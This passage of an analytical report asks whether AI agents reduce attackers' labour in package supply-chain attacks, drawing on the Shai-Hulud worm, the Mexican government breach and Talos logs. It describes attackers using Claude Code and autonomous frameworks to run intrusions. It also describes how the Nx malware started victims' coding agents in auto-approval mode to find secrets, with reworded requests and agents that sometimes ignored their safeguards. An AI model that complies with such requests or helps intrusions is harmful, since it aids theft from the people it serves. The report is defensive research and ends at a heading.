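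Published figures for the wave that began at TanStack differ. Unit 42 documented 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages by the end of 11 May, and counted infected PyPI packages separately. Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm* (2026) gives more than 400 versions of 172 packages across npm and PyPI, all within five hours. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) repeats Unit 42's figures but applies them to both registries. NewMaxx warns that the counts depended on who was tracking and were still changing.

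These are almost certainly counts of one attack with different cut-offs. Hackread names two infected PyPI packages, which would bring Unit 42's 169 to 171, one short of 172. The difference in versions is harder to explain exactly, but the package counts differ even for a single publisher. Unit 42 lists 57 packages from the automation company UiPath, and NewMaxx lists 65.

The reported durations are also consistent. The first TanStack release appeared at 19:20 UTC on 11 May, and an infected Mistral package reached PyPI about four and three-quarter hours later, at about 00:05 on 12 May. Accounts that describe a two-day attack, such as NewMaxx's, are giving the calendar dates. A fair summary is that the attack affected about 170 packages and produced between 370 and a little over 400 malicious versions, nearly all published within five hours.

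The packages did not stay up for long. Mistral's infected npm packages were available for three hours and eight minutes. The number of people who installed them in that time is much less certain. Unit 42 estimates 520 million downloads "in the affected window", the largest published figure, but this is too high. The most popular infected TanStack package has about 12.7 million downloads a week, so even if all 42 packages were that popular, they would need about a week to reach 520 million. Flashpoint gives a nearly identical number, 518 million, as TanStack's cumulative downloads, so Unit 42's figure is surely a cumulative total too.

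Dividing weekly downloads by the hours in a week gives a better estimate. A package with 12.7 million weekly downloads averages about 76,000 an hour, so a malicious version that stays up for an hour could reach that many installations at most. The real number would be lower, because many projects use a fixed older version and build pipelines download the same package repeatedly.

### Signs that AI wrote the code

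Unit 42 judged "with moderate confidence" that the attackers behind the September 2025 worm had used a language model to help write one of its scripts, because the script contained comments and emojis. Language models tend to produce both, but so do people, and programmers copy code that others have generated. An attacker can also delete comments and emojis in seconds. The 2026 versions were heavily scrambled to make analysis difficult, so a lack of comments and emojis in them would be weak evidence that no model was used.

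TeamPCP has since given a more direct answer. The note it published with the worm's code in May 2026 read "Is it vibe coded? Yes. Does it work? Let results speak", according to SC Media's *TeamPCP releases 'vibe coded' Shai-Hulud source code, issues challenge* and The Register (2026). "Vibe coding" means describing a program in plain language and letting an AI model write it. The group was in a position to know, and this would be a strange claim to invent for an audience of other criminals. But its members are anonymous and were advertising their work, and they didn't say in the note how much of the code a model wrote or how much repair that code needed.

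In an unrelated case, Google Threat Intelligence Group expressed high confidence that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a flaw in an administration tool. Their exploit script had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an official-looking severity score that the model had made up. A human attacker would have little reason to invent a score for an unpublished flaw. Unit 42 reports no sign of AI use as distinctive as this in Shai-Hulud.

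Some apparent evidence of AI use is forged. In April and May, the attackers labelled malicious changes as the work of Anthropic's Claude. Flashpoint thinks they wanted the changes to blend in at projects where developers commonly use Claude Code, so the label is not evidence of who or what wrote them.

It seems likely, then, that a model helped to write at least part of the worm. The worm copied itself with ordinary automation, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* calls the November version "a conventional npm supply-chain worm". But the worm's fixed cost, F in the cost formula, may already include some savings from AI, in which case the baseline understates the cost without AI. longform.social describes a worm of the same class with a component for rewriting its own code. The component could work with a language model on the victim's machine, but in practice it only checked whether one was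 running.

### The code release and its copies

On the evening of 12 May 2026, a day after the TanStack attack, TeamPCP put the worm's source code on GitHub. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* calls the release "a full instruction manual" and reports that someone outside the original repositories had already proposed a change to support another operating system. The repositories were taken down, but copies remained. SecurityWeek reports that the code produces a different file each time someone builds it, so defenders can't recognise new copies just by matching fingerprints of old ones.

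TeamPCP also announced a contest. Phoenix Security reports a prize of $1,000 in cryptocurrency for each open-source package compromised, while SC Media describes a challenge to carry out the "biggest supply chain attack".

The first known imitator appeared within five days, when one npm account uploaded four malicious packages. One was a typosquat of a popular package and contained a near-exact copy of the worm. The imitator had apparently changed only an encryption key and the address that received the stolen data. All four packages were still available when OX Security reported them, so they may have stayed up longer than the infected TanStack releases, which people spotted within minutes.

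The four packages also had very few users, with 2,678 weekly downloads in total, compared with 12.7 million for the most popular TanStack package. The imitator had obtained a working worm for free but could not publish to any package that many people already installed. F had fallen almost to zero, but n, the number of machines within reach, stayed small.

An attack on Red Hat on 1 June shows how much that right matters. Someone used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to infect at least 32 packages with a worm called Miasma, which closely follows the released code. These packages had about 80,000 weekly downloads, some 30 times as many as the imitator's. Unit 42 does not know whether the attacker was TeamPCP or another group, and says that the code's release has made it much harder to tell.

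New variants of the family have kept appearing. In early August, one called ChainDrop infected more than 400 npm packages with two billion monthly installations, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher count, perhaps because its source counted releases rather than packages or kept counting for longer. The attackers had taken over GitHub accounts connected to widely used libraries, which gave them the publishing rights that the May imitator lacked.

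After the August arrests, an expert quoted by ReversingLabs pointed out that "arresting the alleged operators doesn't recall the source code". *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September, researchers at the security company Aikido found an old, already documented version of the worm in four new npm releases, 111 days after they had last seen it. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that another variant infected a package from the company Tensorlake on 8 October and targeted credentials, including those for AI services.

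The release makes it harder to claim that agents have opened these attacks to less skilled people. An unskilled attacker in late 2026 doesn't need an agent to write a worm, because a tested one with instructions is available for free. An agent might still help them install it, adapt it or find a way into a popular package. The relevant measure is how much effort an agent saves someone who is already using the free code, which is probably much less than the effort of writing a worm from scratch.

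### Counts of malicious packages

The number of malicious packages has risen, as one might expect if agents were making package attacks much easier. The longest series comes from Sonatype, a company that sells protection against such packages. The 2026 figures below come from Sonatype (2026) and Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* (2026). For 2025, the two quarterly figures come from BetaNews' *Open-source malware targets data exfiltration* (2025) and BetaNews' *Open source malware up 140 percent*, and the full-year figure comes from Particle.news' *Sonatype Report Flags Industrialized Open‑Source Malware as Downloads Reach 9.8 Trillion* (2026).

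| Period | New malicious packages | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 16,279 | 845,204 |
| July–September 2025 | 34,319 | 877,522 |
| All of 2025 | 454,648 | over 1.233 million |
| January–March 2026 | 21,764 | 1,346,867 |
| April–June 2026 | about 450,000 (by subtraction) | over 1.8 million |

By these figures, the first half of 2026 added around 475,000 packages, more than the whole of 2025. Almost all of them came in the second quarter, which had about twenty times as many as the first. There was a similar jump in 2025, with roughly 355,000 packages in the last quarter. A few automated campaigns that upload packages in bulk would explain jumps of this size better than attacks gradually becoming easier. Sonatype describes the spring of 2026 as a period of large-scale package publication and misuse of registries.

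Many of the packages in the count aren't the kind of attack on developers that this report covers. Sonatype's PyPI figures for that quarter include 3,286 "potentially unwanted applications" and 2,155 packages that stole secrets. On npm, which supplied 96.6% of the quarter's total, the main categories were trojans and "repository abuse", a label for misuse of the registry that can cover bulk spam. The TanStack and AntV waves, perhaps the two most damaging package attacks of the quarter, infected 492 npm packages between them, or about one in 900 of the packages Sonatype added.

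The count also rises when people scan more or use better scanners, even if attackers do nothing new, because it includes only packages that someone has detected. Bulk scanning with language models, such as Socket's, could by itself produce a rise that could be mistaken for the effect of attackers using agents.

Sonatype's totals also don't quite add up. Adding the 21,764 packages it found by March to the roughly 1.233 million it had at the end of 2025 gives about 1.255 million, some 92,000 below the total it published. The company may have reclassified older packages or added ones it had missed. Its editions also give different starting dates for the series. Sonatype warns that quantity alone "cannot function as a proper risk model".

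Counting campaigns would avoid the spam, but researchers don't agree on what a campaign is. Unit 42 describes five separate attacks from the Shai-Hulud family between 22 April and 1 June 2026. Flashpoint counts four "waves" of TeamPCP attacks that year, one of which consists of the theft from GitHub and the group becoming co-owner of a criminal forum.

### What agents could still add

The worms show that attackers do not need agents to compromise hundreds of packages in an hour, since a script with one maintainer's account did it. A faster script would not help much, because the old one already publishes every two seconds. This supports Hutchins' view that criminals never lacked volume, and it fits Hughes and colleagues' argument that ready-made code was easy to get.

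Agents could still help with the parts of these attacks that were harder than writing the script. The TanStack attack depended on someone noticing that three weaknesses could work together, and an agent that could search thousands of projects for similar combinations would give attackers many more ways in. The thieves also had 500,000 stolen credentials to sort, about 500 for each organisation. At five minutes each, a person would need over 40,000 hours to decide what they were good for. Malware can test automatically whether a credential works, but deciding which working credentials are most valuable requires some judgement about the victim.

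The 2026 attacks are also an imperfect baseline for a world without agents. By then many developers had coding agents that installed packages for them, and agents must have made some of the infected installations. The 2026 worm altered agents' settings so that it could survive a clean-up. The published counts cover packages, versions and repositories, and do not show who or what started each installation.

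Comparing 2025 with 2026 won't isolate the effect of AI either. Known waves rose from two in the last four months of 2025 to five in 40 days in spring 2026, and coding models improved a great deal over the same period. But by then the attackers also had tested tools and credentials from earlier thefts, and in mid-May the tools became available to everyone else.

The attackers' own records would be the most direct evidence for distinguishing between these explanations. Australian police are still examining a large amount of seized data. If it includes conversations with AI models and dated drafts of the code, investigators could see which tasks the group gave to a model and how long those tasks took before and after it began using one.

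If free code is bringing in new attackers, most new worms should descend from Shai-Hulud, whereas if agents are bringing them in, more worms should have no common ancestor. The main worms described here since May are all related to Shai-Hulud, which favours the first explanation. This is only weak evidence, though, because researchers find relatives of known malware more easily than unfamiliar malware.

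Installation logs would be useful data on the victims' side if they recorded whether a person, a build pipeline or an agent made each request. If agents made 20% of all installations on a given day but 35% of the malicious ones, for example, an installation by an agent would be about 2.2 times as likely to be malicious as any other. If the two shares were equal, agents would add to the danger only by increasing the total number of installations. Registries have records of downloads and the makers of harnesses have records of agents' commands, so they would probably need to combine the two to answer the question.

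## Whether agents save attackers labour

TeamPCP's conversations with AI models are not public, but investigators have recovered similar records from other attackers. These records, along with threat reports from AI and security companies, are the best evidence on how much work agents save. Agents can lead to more attacks by saving existing attackers time or by allowing people who lack the skills to carry out attacks. The evidence is fairly good that agents save capable attackers time, but mixed on whether they make up for missing skill. Very little of this evidence comes from attacks on packages.

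### One attacker, nine government agencies

The most detailed record comes from Mexico, where a single attacker reportedly broke into nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1* credits the discovery to the research firm Gambit Security and says Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands sent to government computers. Researchers recovered the records from servers the attacker controlled. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 AI-run commands across 34 sessions.

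Each prompt therefore produced almost five commands. As an illustration, if a person needed two minutes to write each prompt or to work out and type each command, the prompts would have taken about 36 hours and the commands about 177. The agent would then have saved about 141 hours, or three and a half working weeks. The real saving could be smaller, because an expert might have needed far fewer commands, or larger, because a less skilled attacker might have had to study for weeks before writing some of them.

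The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse data from the compromised servers, and gave Claude Code new tasks based on the results. This analysis may have saved more labour than automating the commands did, because programmers have automated commands for decades, but until recently a person had to read an unfamiliar organisation's files and decide what to do next. However, Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Gambit found the attacker used a mixture of manual techniques and AI automation.

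Mexico's tax authority and national electoral institute, two of the supposed victims, deny the break-in, according to SC Media. But Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. Anthropic is very unlikely to have banned accounts over an invented campaign, so someone almost certainly did use Claude in this way. The bans don't confirm Gambit's claim that the attacker took 195 million citizens' records.

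An earlier case rests on weaker evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, its name for a group linked to China, had used Claude Code for espionage. Two summaries by security vendors agree on the division of labour. Bricklayer's *Inside the First Multi-Agent AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* says the model handled most of the tactical decisions, and Cofide's *A new class of attacker* says people checked its work or intervened at a few key stages. But Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed the report because Anthropic published no technical traces that others could look for. Only Anthropic's monitoring had detected the campaign.

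Cofide suggests that an attack of this scale might have been impossible without an agent. That claim seems too strong for a state-backed group, which could have assigned more people to the work. It is more plausible for the lone attacker in Mexico, who presumably couldn't have done so.

### A mass credential theft in under six hours

Google Threat Intelligence Group published the best-known case about speed in September 2026. In the second quarter of that year, an attacker inside one organisation's cloud account combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of prepared instructions into a system that scanned for weaknesses and collected credentials. CyberInsider reports that it compromised thousands of third-party credentials. The agents handled errors and changed network addresses without continuous human input.

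It is less clear what the six hours include. ITPro's *Google cyber researchers warn hackers are ramping up automated attacks* counts planning, building and carrying out the campaign, and says agents were also involved in the first break-in. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) describes the attacker breaking in first and assembling the agents afterwards. Riley also calls the agents' instructions preconfigured, so the work of writing them probably isn't part of the six hours.

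Planning and building a new campaign within the same working day is more unusual than running it quickly. In the AntV attack, the worm published 639 malicious package versions in about an hour without needing a model.

Suppose a programmer would have needed 40 hours, at $50 an hour, to do what took this attacker six. The agents would have saved $1,700, or 34 cents for each credential if 5,000 were stolen. That saving hardly matters to a thief who can sell even a few of them. The time saved matters more, because an attacker who needs six hours per campaign can run six campaigns in the week that one used to take, provided there are enough worthwhile targets.

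Google separately found an exposed server belonging to another operation, which had built an agent-based reconnaissance platform. The platform later appeared as a working dashboard for organising and validating more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Reviewing that many by hand, at five minutes each, would take about a working year. The agents would have saved most of that time only if they judged which secrets were worth using as well as testing them.

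According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers thought the six-hour campaign was significant for how quickly and independently agents coordinated existing techniques. They did not find a new technique in it. This fits the first view of agents, that they make attacks less work without making anything new possible.

### Attacks that run without an operator

By late October, Google was describing agents that needed less supervision. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident-response unit Mandiant, covers highly automated intrusions by attackers using ready-made frameworks, which are programs that coordinate agents through the stages of a break-in. Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to find weaknesses by attacking their systems, use the same kind of tool.

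ARTEX's author withdrew it on 8 October, but the FBI says that modified copies and a paid edition are still in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). As with the Shai-Hulud code, part of the labour saving comes from sharing, because an attacker who downloads a framework doesn't have to build one, however good or bad its model is. One copy of ARTEX carried a backdoor, so criminals who download it may have to use some of the time they save to check it.

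On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that monitors widely used software for security updates. When an update appears, agents work out which flaw it fixes, write an attack on that flaw and run it against targets that have not yet updated. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Skilled people have long studied updates in this way, but each new update took some of their time.

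A person was still involved somewhere, since the system's configuration file contained instructions for a human user. Mancini (2026) reports in The Hill that Google places the current threat at "Stage 5" on its own scale, where AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The accounts are compatible if someone sets up the system and then leaves it alone. In the cost formula, human labour would then belong almost entirely to the fixed cost, F, and the cost of each additional target, v, would be little more than the price of computing.

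In September, Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets, but ten weeks later it had. Attackers may have developed one over the autumn, or Google may have found one that was already running.

Attempts that take little labour often fail. After the developers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. If p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, falls in proportion to the labour each attempt takes, the attacker saves no labour per successful attack. Google's analysts also found that the autonomous tools leave conspicuous traces, which should help defenders lower p further.

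Another of Google's figures suggests that some of the attempts succeed. Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them) in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The timing fits the idea that agents save attackers labour. But the count includes only flaws that somebody caught attackers using, and defenders have also been using AI to look for intrusions, so some of the rise may come from better detection.

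### What attackers' logs show about skill

Most of these cases show what an attacker achieved, but not how skilled the attacker was beforehand. An analysis published in August 2026 by Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, offers better evidence on skill. AI tools log users' prompts on the machines where they run, and Talos studied logs and other files that attackers had left behind. It assessed the skill of several attackers from the questions they asked and the mistakes they made.

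| Attacker, as Talos describes them | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Novice who wanted to knock websites offline | Wrote the tool | A basic version worked, and the attacker seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions, but depended on the model for every repair |
| Experienced bulk mailer with limited programming skills | Built and maintained a mailing platform | The platform ran with persistent faults |
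| French-speaking credential thief, a fair operator but a weaker programmer | Turned public attack code into a large-scale harvester | Stolen data from 54 targets, with 9,180 on the list |
| Portuguese-speaking junior security tester | Ran more than 500 commands in 64 sessions | In one attack, about 1.9 million password guesses and no successful login |
| Chinese-speaking operator | Took more than 4,200 actions in two sessions | Reached private camera recordings, but failed to take over the server |
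| Operators of Hephaestus, a framework of specialised agents | Ran whole intrusions unattended | Several successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia |

Talos concludes that what attackers gain depends largely on their existing skill. Novices could make malicious tools that technically worked, but struggled to improve or update them. Skilled attackers built platforms that surprised Talos's own researchers. Hutchins found much the same about novices when he tried using AI to write malware, but he found only a modest gain for an expert. Talos's cases suggest that experts can gain much more, at least when they use agents to run attacks as well as write code.

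The mailing platform shows how an agent can create work. In much of the logs, the agent is trying to repair faults that its own earlier changes introduced. One fault made messages fail an authenticity check throughout the recorded period, and Gmail eventually began limiting the mail. The owner still got a platform that they probably could not have built alone, but counting only the hours of programming the agent replaced would overstate the labour it saved.

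Another of Talos's cases shows how easily an investigator could overstate AI's role in an attack. A Turkish-speaking attacker hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency and at one point had 582 of them connected. The attacker used AI throughout the same server environment, mostly to manage and repair services, but the recovered conversations don't connect AI to the mining software. The attacker also wanted several AI workers to operate in parallel, but Talos found no evidence that this ever worked.

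Refusals by the models slowed some of these attackers and not others.

Talos doesn't say how many logs it collected or how many attackers they came from, so we can't tell from its cases how common each outcome is. It also looked only at people who had used AI. Many attackers might get nothing useful from an agent and go back to their old tools, but few of them would appear in a collection like this.

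### How much of this concerns packages

The Mexican attacker broke into government systems, and the attackers in Google's November report targeted websites. Talos's main cases include no poisoned package either. Agents are well suited to attacking servers because many servers have known flaws and an agent can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked. A package attacker first needs the right to publish something that people install.

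The closest link to supply-chain and developer-machine attacks is the theft of developers' credentials. The French-speaking thief's harvester searched for credentials to 13 services that host source code, although it found them on web servers. SecurityBrief reports another intrusion in which the attacker used an exposed GitHub token to enter a company's cloud, then ran AI models on the company's account.

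Check Point Research reports that Bissa Scanner, a platform for attacking websites in bulk, had more than 900 confirmed victims. Its operator used Claude Code to understand and troubleshoot the scanner's code, and to identify the most valuable access the scanner had gained. The operator also deliberately collected credentials for AI services. An attacker with such credentials can run agents at the victim's expense, which brings v still closer to zero.

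In a statement quoted by SecurityBrief, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a shift from "passive, endpoint-focused infostealers to offensive agentic harvesting". Endpoints are users' own machines, such as laptops. If agents can find enough credentials on badly protected servers, some attackers may have less reason to target developers' laptops.

The main evidence about packages is the research behind Amazon's statement that AI is changing what malicious packages look like. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links several compromises of popular npm libraries to one group. MeriTalk's *Amazon Links North Korea to Open Source Software Attacks* dates the findings to 29 July 2026 and names the libraries as axios, debug, chalk and typo-crypto. eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea’s Sapphire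 Sleet* (2026) reports that the four attacks took place between March 2025 and March 2026, and that Amazon attributes them to the group with medium confidence.

AI may have helped the group write convincing packages, but TechRadar's *Amazon flags North Korean hacker group* reports that the group got them published by manipulating maintainers whom users already trusted. Agents could conceivably save labour on this manipulation too, since deceiving a maintainer takes research and tailored messages. Amazon's statement about AI, however, concerns the packages and attempts to probe AI-based code systems, not the manipulation of maintainers.

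Four known attacks in about a year is also a slow rate for a state-backed group. If writing malicious code had been the main obstacle, AI would probably have helped the group carry out many more. The group seems more likely to have spent most of its effort finding and deceiving the right maintainers. This evidence is weak, because Amazon may have linked only some of the group's attacks to it.

Google also says AI coding tools have led attackers to target developers and their AI assistants more often, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). Its main example is TeamPCP's campaigns. These show that developers have become more attractive targets, but that doesn't establish whether attacking them now takes less work.

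### How much AI malware reaches real victims

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examines 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. These included programs that a language model had helped write, programs that sent requests to a model while running, and ordinary malware that used an AI product's name. Twelve of the samples (3%) had appeared on customers' computers protected by Palo Alto Networks. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, files that security teams used to test their defences, or ordinary malware with AI branding.

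Seven of the 12 were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec, which several research teams believe was partly written by a language model. FunkSec's developers compiled all seven within six days in January 2025. Unit 42 takes this as a sign of AI assistance, but it is a weak one, since a programmer working without AI can easily compile a changed program several times a day. The most widespread sample, a fake recipe app, reached more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 treats it as a case of AI branding attracting victims.

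The 3% figure does not measure how often attackers use AI. Unit 42's records from customers' computers end in June 2025, before the Mexican breach and the six-hour theft, so they include no malware written later. The study also counts files, but an agent that runs commands on someone else's server may leave no malware behind. Finally, the study can include AI-written malware only if someone has noticed that AI wrote it.

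The study is better evidence that writing malware is a small part of a successful attack. Unit 42 argues that creating a sample is a different problem from deploying it against a defended target, and that malware authors have not used AI to solve the deployment problem. In a separate interview published by Unit 42, its senior director of threat intelligence, Andy Piazza, says that AI lowers the barrier to entry and streamlines some stages of an attack, but that organisations don't yet need to redesign their defences because of it. Google's November findings suggest that Unit 42's conclusion about deployment is out of date for attacks on websites. It may still hold for packages, where the attacker also has to gain the right to publish.

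### Why the cases are hard to compare

The published cases are a very selective sample. Check Point Research says that every operation it documented came to light through an attacker's mistake or an AI provider's monitoring, not through the victims' own defences. Careful attackers are therefore missing, and because they may gain the most from agents, the sample may understate how much labour agents save. Publishers' preference for striking cases has the opposite effect, since a company is unlikely to write a report about a criminal who tried to use a chatbot and gave up.

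Each company also sees only part of the activity. Anthropic can watch people who use Claude, and Google can watch Gemini's users and learn from the victims who hire Mandiant. Neither can easily watch a model that attackers run themselves. The Hacker News reports that a group linked to China is suspected of running such a model inside victims' cloud accounts, which hides the group's prompts from commercial providers. If more attackers do this, AI companies could report fewer cases even as attackers use agents more.

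A more basic problem is that almost none of the cases includes a comparison with the same work done without AI. Perhaps the closest is an estimate by a security researcher who found a 13-year-old flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. Check Point Research reports that the researcher attributed about 80% of the work to Claude. If the remaining 20% is all that's left for a person, the researcher could find up to five such flaws in the time one used to take. But this is one person's estimate of one success, and it doesn't include how long the work would have taken by hand or how many other searches found nothing.

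Speeding up one intrusion also does not necessarily help an attacker reach many machines. The Mexican attacker wrote about 120 prompts for each agency. At the same rate, 1,000 organisations would take roughly 120,000 prompts, or 4,000 hours at two minutes each. The agent greatly reduced the labour of a targeted attack, but each victim still took far more labour than with a poisoned package, for which v was already close to zero. Google's November case suggests that agents can remove most of the remaining human work when the targets all share one flaw. Nobody has yet documented a similar reduction for attacks that require winning the trust of one maintainer after another.

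### A study that would measure the saving

A randomised experiment could directly measure how much labour agents save attackers. Researchers would recruit people with different levels of skill and randomly give a coding agent to half of those at each level. Everyone would work in an isolated copy of a package ecosystem, with invented maintainers and harmless files in place of malware. Both halves would have the public tools that attackers can already download, so that the comparison measures what the agent adds to them.

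Studies should report human hours per success, including the time people spend writing prompts and checking and repairing the agent's work. Suppose people without an agent take 20 hours per attempt and succeed 40% of the time, while people with one take eight hours and succeed 20% of the time. The first group would need 50 hours per success and the second would need 40. The agent would cut the hours per attempt by 60% but the hours per success by only 20%.

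The experiment would also have to time each stage of a campaign separately. If programming takes ten hours of a 100-hour campaign, an agent that does all the programming saves at most 10% of the time. If Hughes and colleagues are right, the savings would be large on code and small on everything else. Google's analysts would presumably expect savings in most stages. Separate results for novices and experts would test Talos's conclusion that an attacker's skill determines the gain.

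An experiment can't reproduce a real attacker's motives or fear of arrest, and the sale of stolen data would be hard to simulate. Firms that investigate break-ins could fill some of these gaps by recording, for every case, whether they found traces of an agent, how long each stage took and how many people seemed to be involved. They would also have to publish the cases without an agent, because today's threat reports lack that comparison.

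## Whether agents on a victim's machine help the intruder

An attacker who gets malware onto a developer's machine may find a coding agent there and try to use it. The best-measured attempt is the August 2025 attack on Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. The attack is also called "s1ngularity", after the names of the repositories where the stolen data appeared. The agents contributed little to it. In three other incidents, attackers mainly used agents as trusted programs to hide in or to start malware. But the credentials that agents use are now also worth stealing, which makes developers' machines more valuable targets.

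### The attack on Nx

*s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) describes how the attacker exploited a flaw in the Nx project's build pipeline to steal its npm publishing credential. The first malicious version appeared at 22:32 UTC on 26 August, and npm removed the affected versions just over four hours later. By then the attacker had published eight malicious versions of the main package, which had about 4 million downloads a week. At that rate, the package would have had about 100,000 downloads in those four hours, though many would have been of older, safe versions. Some victims had not chosen to install anything, because an editor extension for Nx automatically downloaded the newest version to check its version number.

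Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) dates the attack to mid-September and says it began with phishing. Both details fit the first Shai-Hulud worm much better, so Okta may have confused the two attacks.

Most of the malware was conventional. It collected the victim's GitHub and npm tokens, along with environment variables (settings that often include passwords), and posted them in a public repository under the victim's account. It also checked for three coding agents: Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent in auto-approval mode and asked it to list files that might contain something valuable. Ordinary code then copied the listed files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says the malware treated the agent as "an available reconnaissance capability". Nobody had tampered with the model, and the agent had not brought the malware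 onto the machine.

According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked publicly. Wiz collected data from over a thousand of these cases and examined how the agents performed.

About half of the victims had at least one of the three agents installed. Most of these had Claude, while roughly 15% had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q. Some of the agents couldn't run because the account was out of credit, the login failed, or the user had never accepted the mode that skips approval.

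Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but its default limits on which folders it could search blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. Many agents that did comply searched only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, Wiz says the AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases.

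The agents' lists led to the theft of more than 20,000 files from 225 users. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in those files. The whole attack leaked over 2,000 verified secrets, so the agents contributed at most about 5%. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency, although the malware had looked for it.

The agents probably contributed even less to the damage that followed. On 28 August, the attackers began using stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. The malware's ordinary code had stolen the tokens, and a simple script published the repositories. Wiz counted at least 480 compromised accounts and more than 6,700 repositories. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, counted 10,767 repositories and found 11,168 valid secrets in them, more than a hundred times as many as the agents had found.

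This second phase was possible because few victims had cancelled their tokens. More than a day after GitHub took down the leaked data, almost 90% of the GitHub tokens still worked. Only about 5% still worked after GitHub cancelled them in bulk.

### Why GitGuardian's figures differ

GitGuardian measured the agents' performance separately and reported lower figures for how many victims had one.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
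|---|---|---|
| Sample | Over 1,000 cases | Probably 1,079 repositories containing a secret |
| Had an agent | About 50% of victims | 33% of systems |
| AI step succeeded | Under 25% of cases | 95 of 366 targeted systems (26%) |
| Meaning of success | The agent helped to leak data | The agent wrote the requested list |

GitGuardian doesn't say what its 33% is a share of, but 366 is about 34% of 1,079, so the company was probably counting repositories. The malware could create several repositories for one person if it ran several times. Suppose it runs once on a developer's laptop that has Claude, and twice in the developer's build pipeline, which has no agent. Counting people gives one victim with an agent, while counting repositories gives three systems, only one of which has an agent. This could explain much of the gap. GitGuardian also published its figures on 28 August, while Wiz's analysis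 covers events up to at least 31 August.

The Wiz and GitGuardian success rates look almost identical, but they may measure different things. Wiz saw files leak in 250 cases, just under a quarter of its whole sample. If its success rate is a share of that whole sample, about half of the machines with an agent produced something. If the rate is instead a share of the machines with an agent, there were roughly 125 successes, and the other 125 cases were presumably those where only harmless Nx files leaked. This second reading is closer to GitGuardian's result. Under either reading, the agents failed about half the time or more.

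Neither sample shows how many developers had agents in August 2025. The malware could publish a victim's data only if the victim was logged in to GitHub's command-line tool, and people who use that tool may be more likely than other developers to use coding agents.

### What the agents added

In the cost formula, the agents affected only the value taken from each machine. They raised the number of stolen credentials by at most about 5%. The value could have risen by more than that, since a single corporate cloud credential may be worth more than hundreds of personal ones. But Wiz doesn't report any later break-in that depended on a credential an agent had found.

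Even 5% may overstate what the agents added, because a conventional search might have found many of the same files. Credentials tend to be in files with predictable names, and Wiz concluded in an earlier analysis that the attackers could have done everything with code written beforehand.

More reliable agents would not have changed the outcome much either, because the agents found too little on each machine. The 250 cases in which files leaked produced fewer than 0.4 valid secrets each on average. If a working agent had done equally well on all of the thousand or so machines in Wiz's sample, the agents would have found about 400 secrets at most, or a fifth of the total from the attack.

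Charging the models to the victims' accounts saved the attacker very little money. Searching 1,700 people's files would have cost around $700 to $1,100 at the rate of 40 to 67 cents per person in Carlini and colleagues' email experiment. It is more useful to the attacker that an agent on the victim's machine can inspect files where they are, so the attacker doesn't have to copy a whole disk to find out which parts are worth having.

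Okta rates the technique more highly. Its article cites Paul McCarty, a researcher at the security company Safety, who found at least four versions of the request to the agents, while Wiz found three. The attacker was apparently experimenting during the attack, and at least one change made refusals more common. In McCarty's own tests, agents sometimes ignored their safeguards altogether. Okta concludes that agents are unpredictable but "reliable enough at scale". This is true in that a refusal does the attacker almost no harm, so even a low success rate brings some gain, though the gain in this attack was small.

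Listing files was also a simple task for a coding agent. An agent might be much more useful for recognising that a victim maintains a package that thousands of projects depend on, or for working out which of a company's systems a credential opens. The Nx attacker didn't ask for this kind of judgement, so the attack provides no evidence of how good agents are at it.

### Whether newer models would do better

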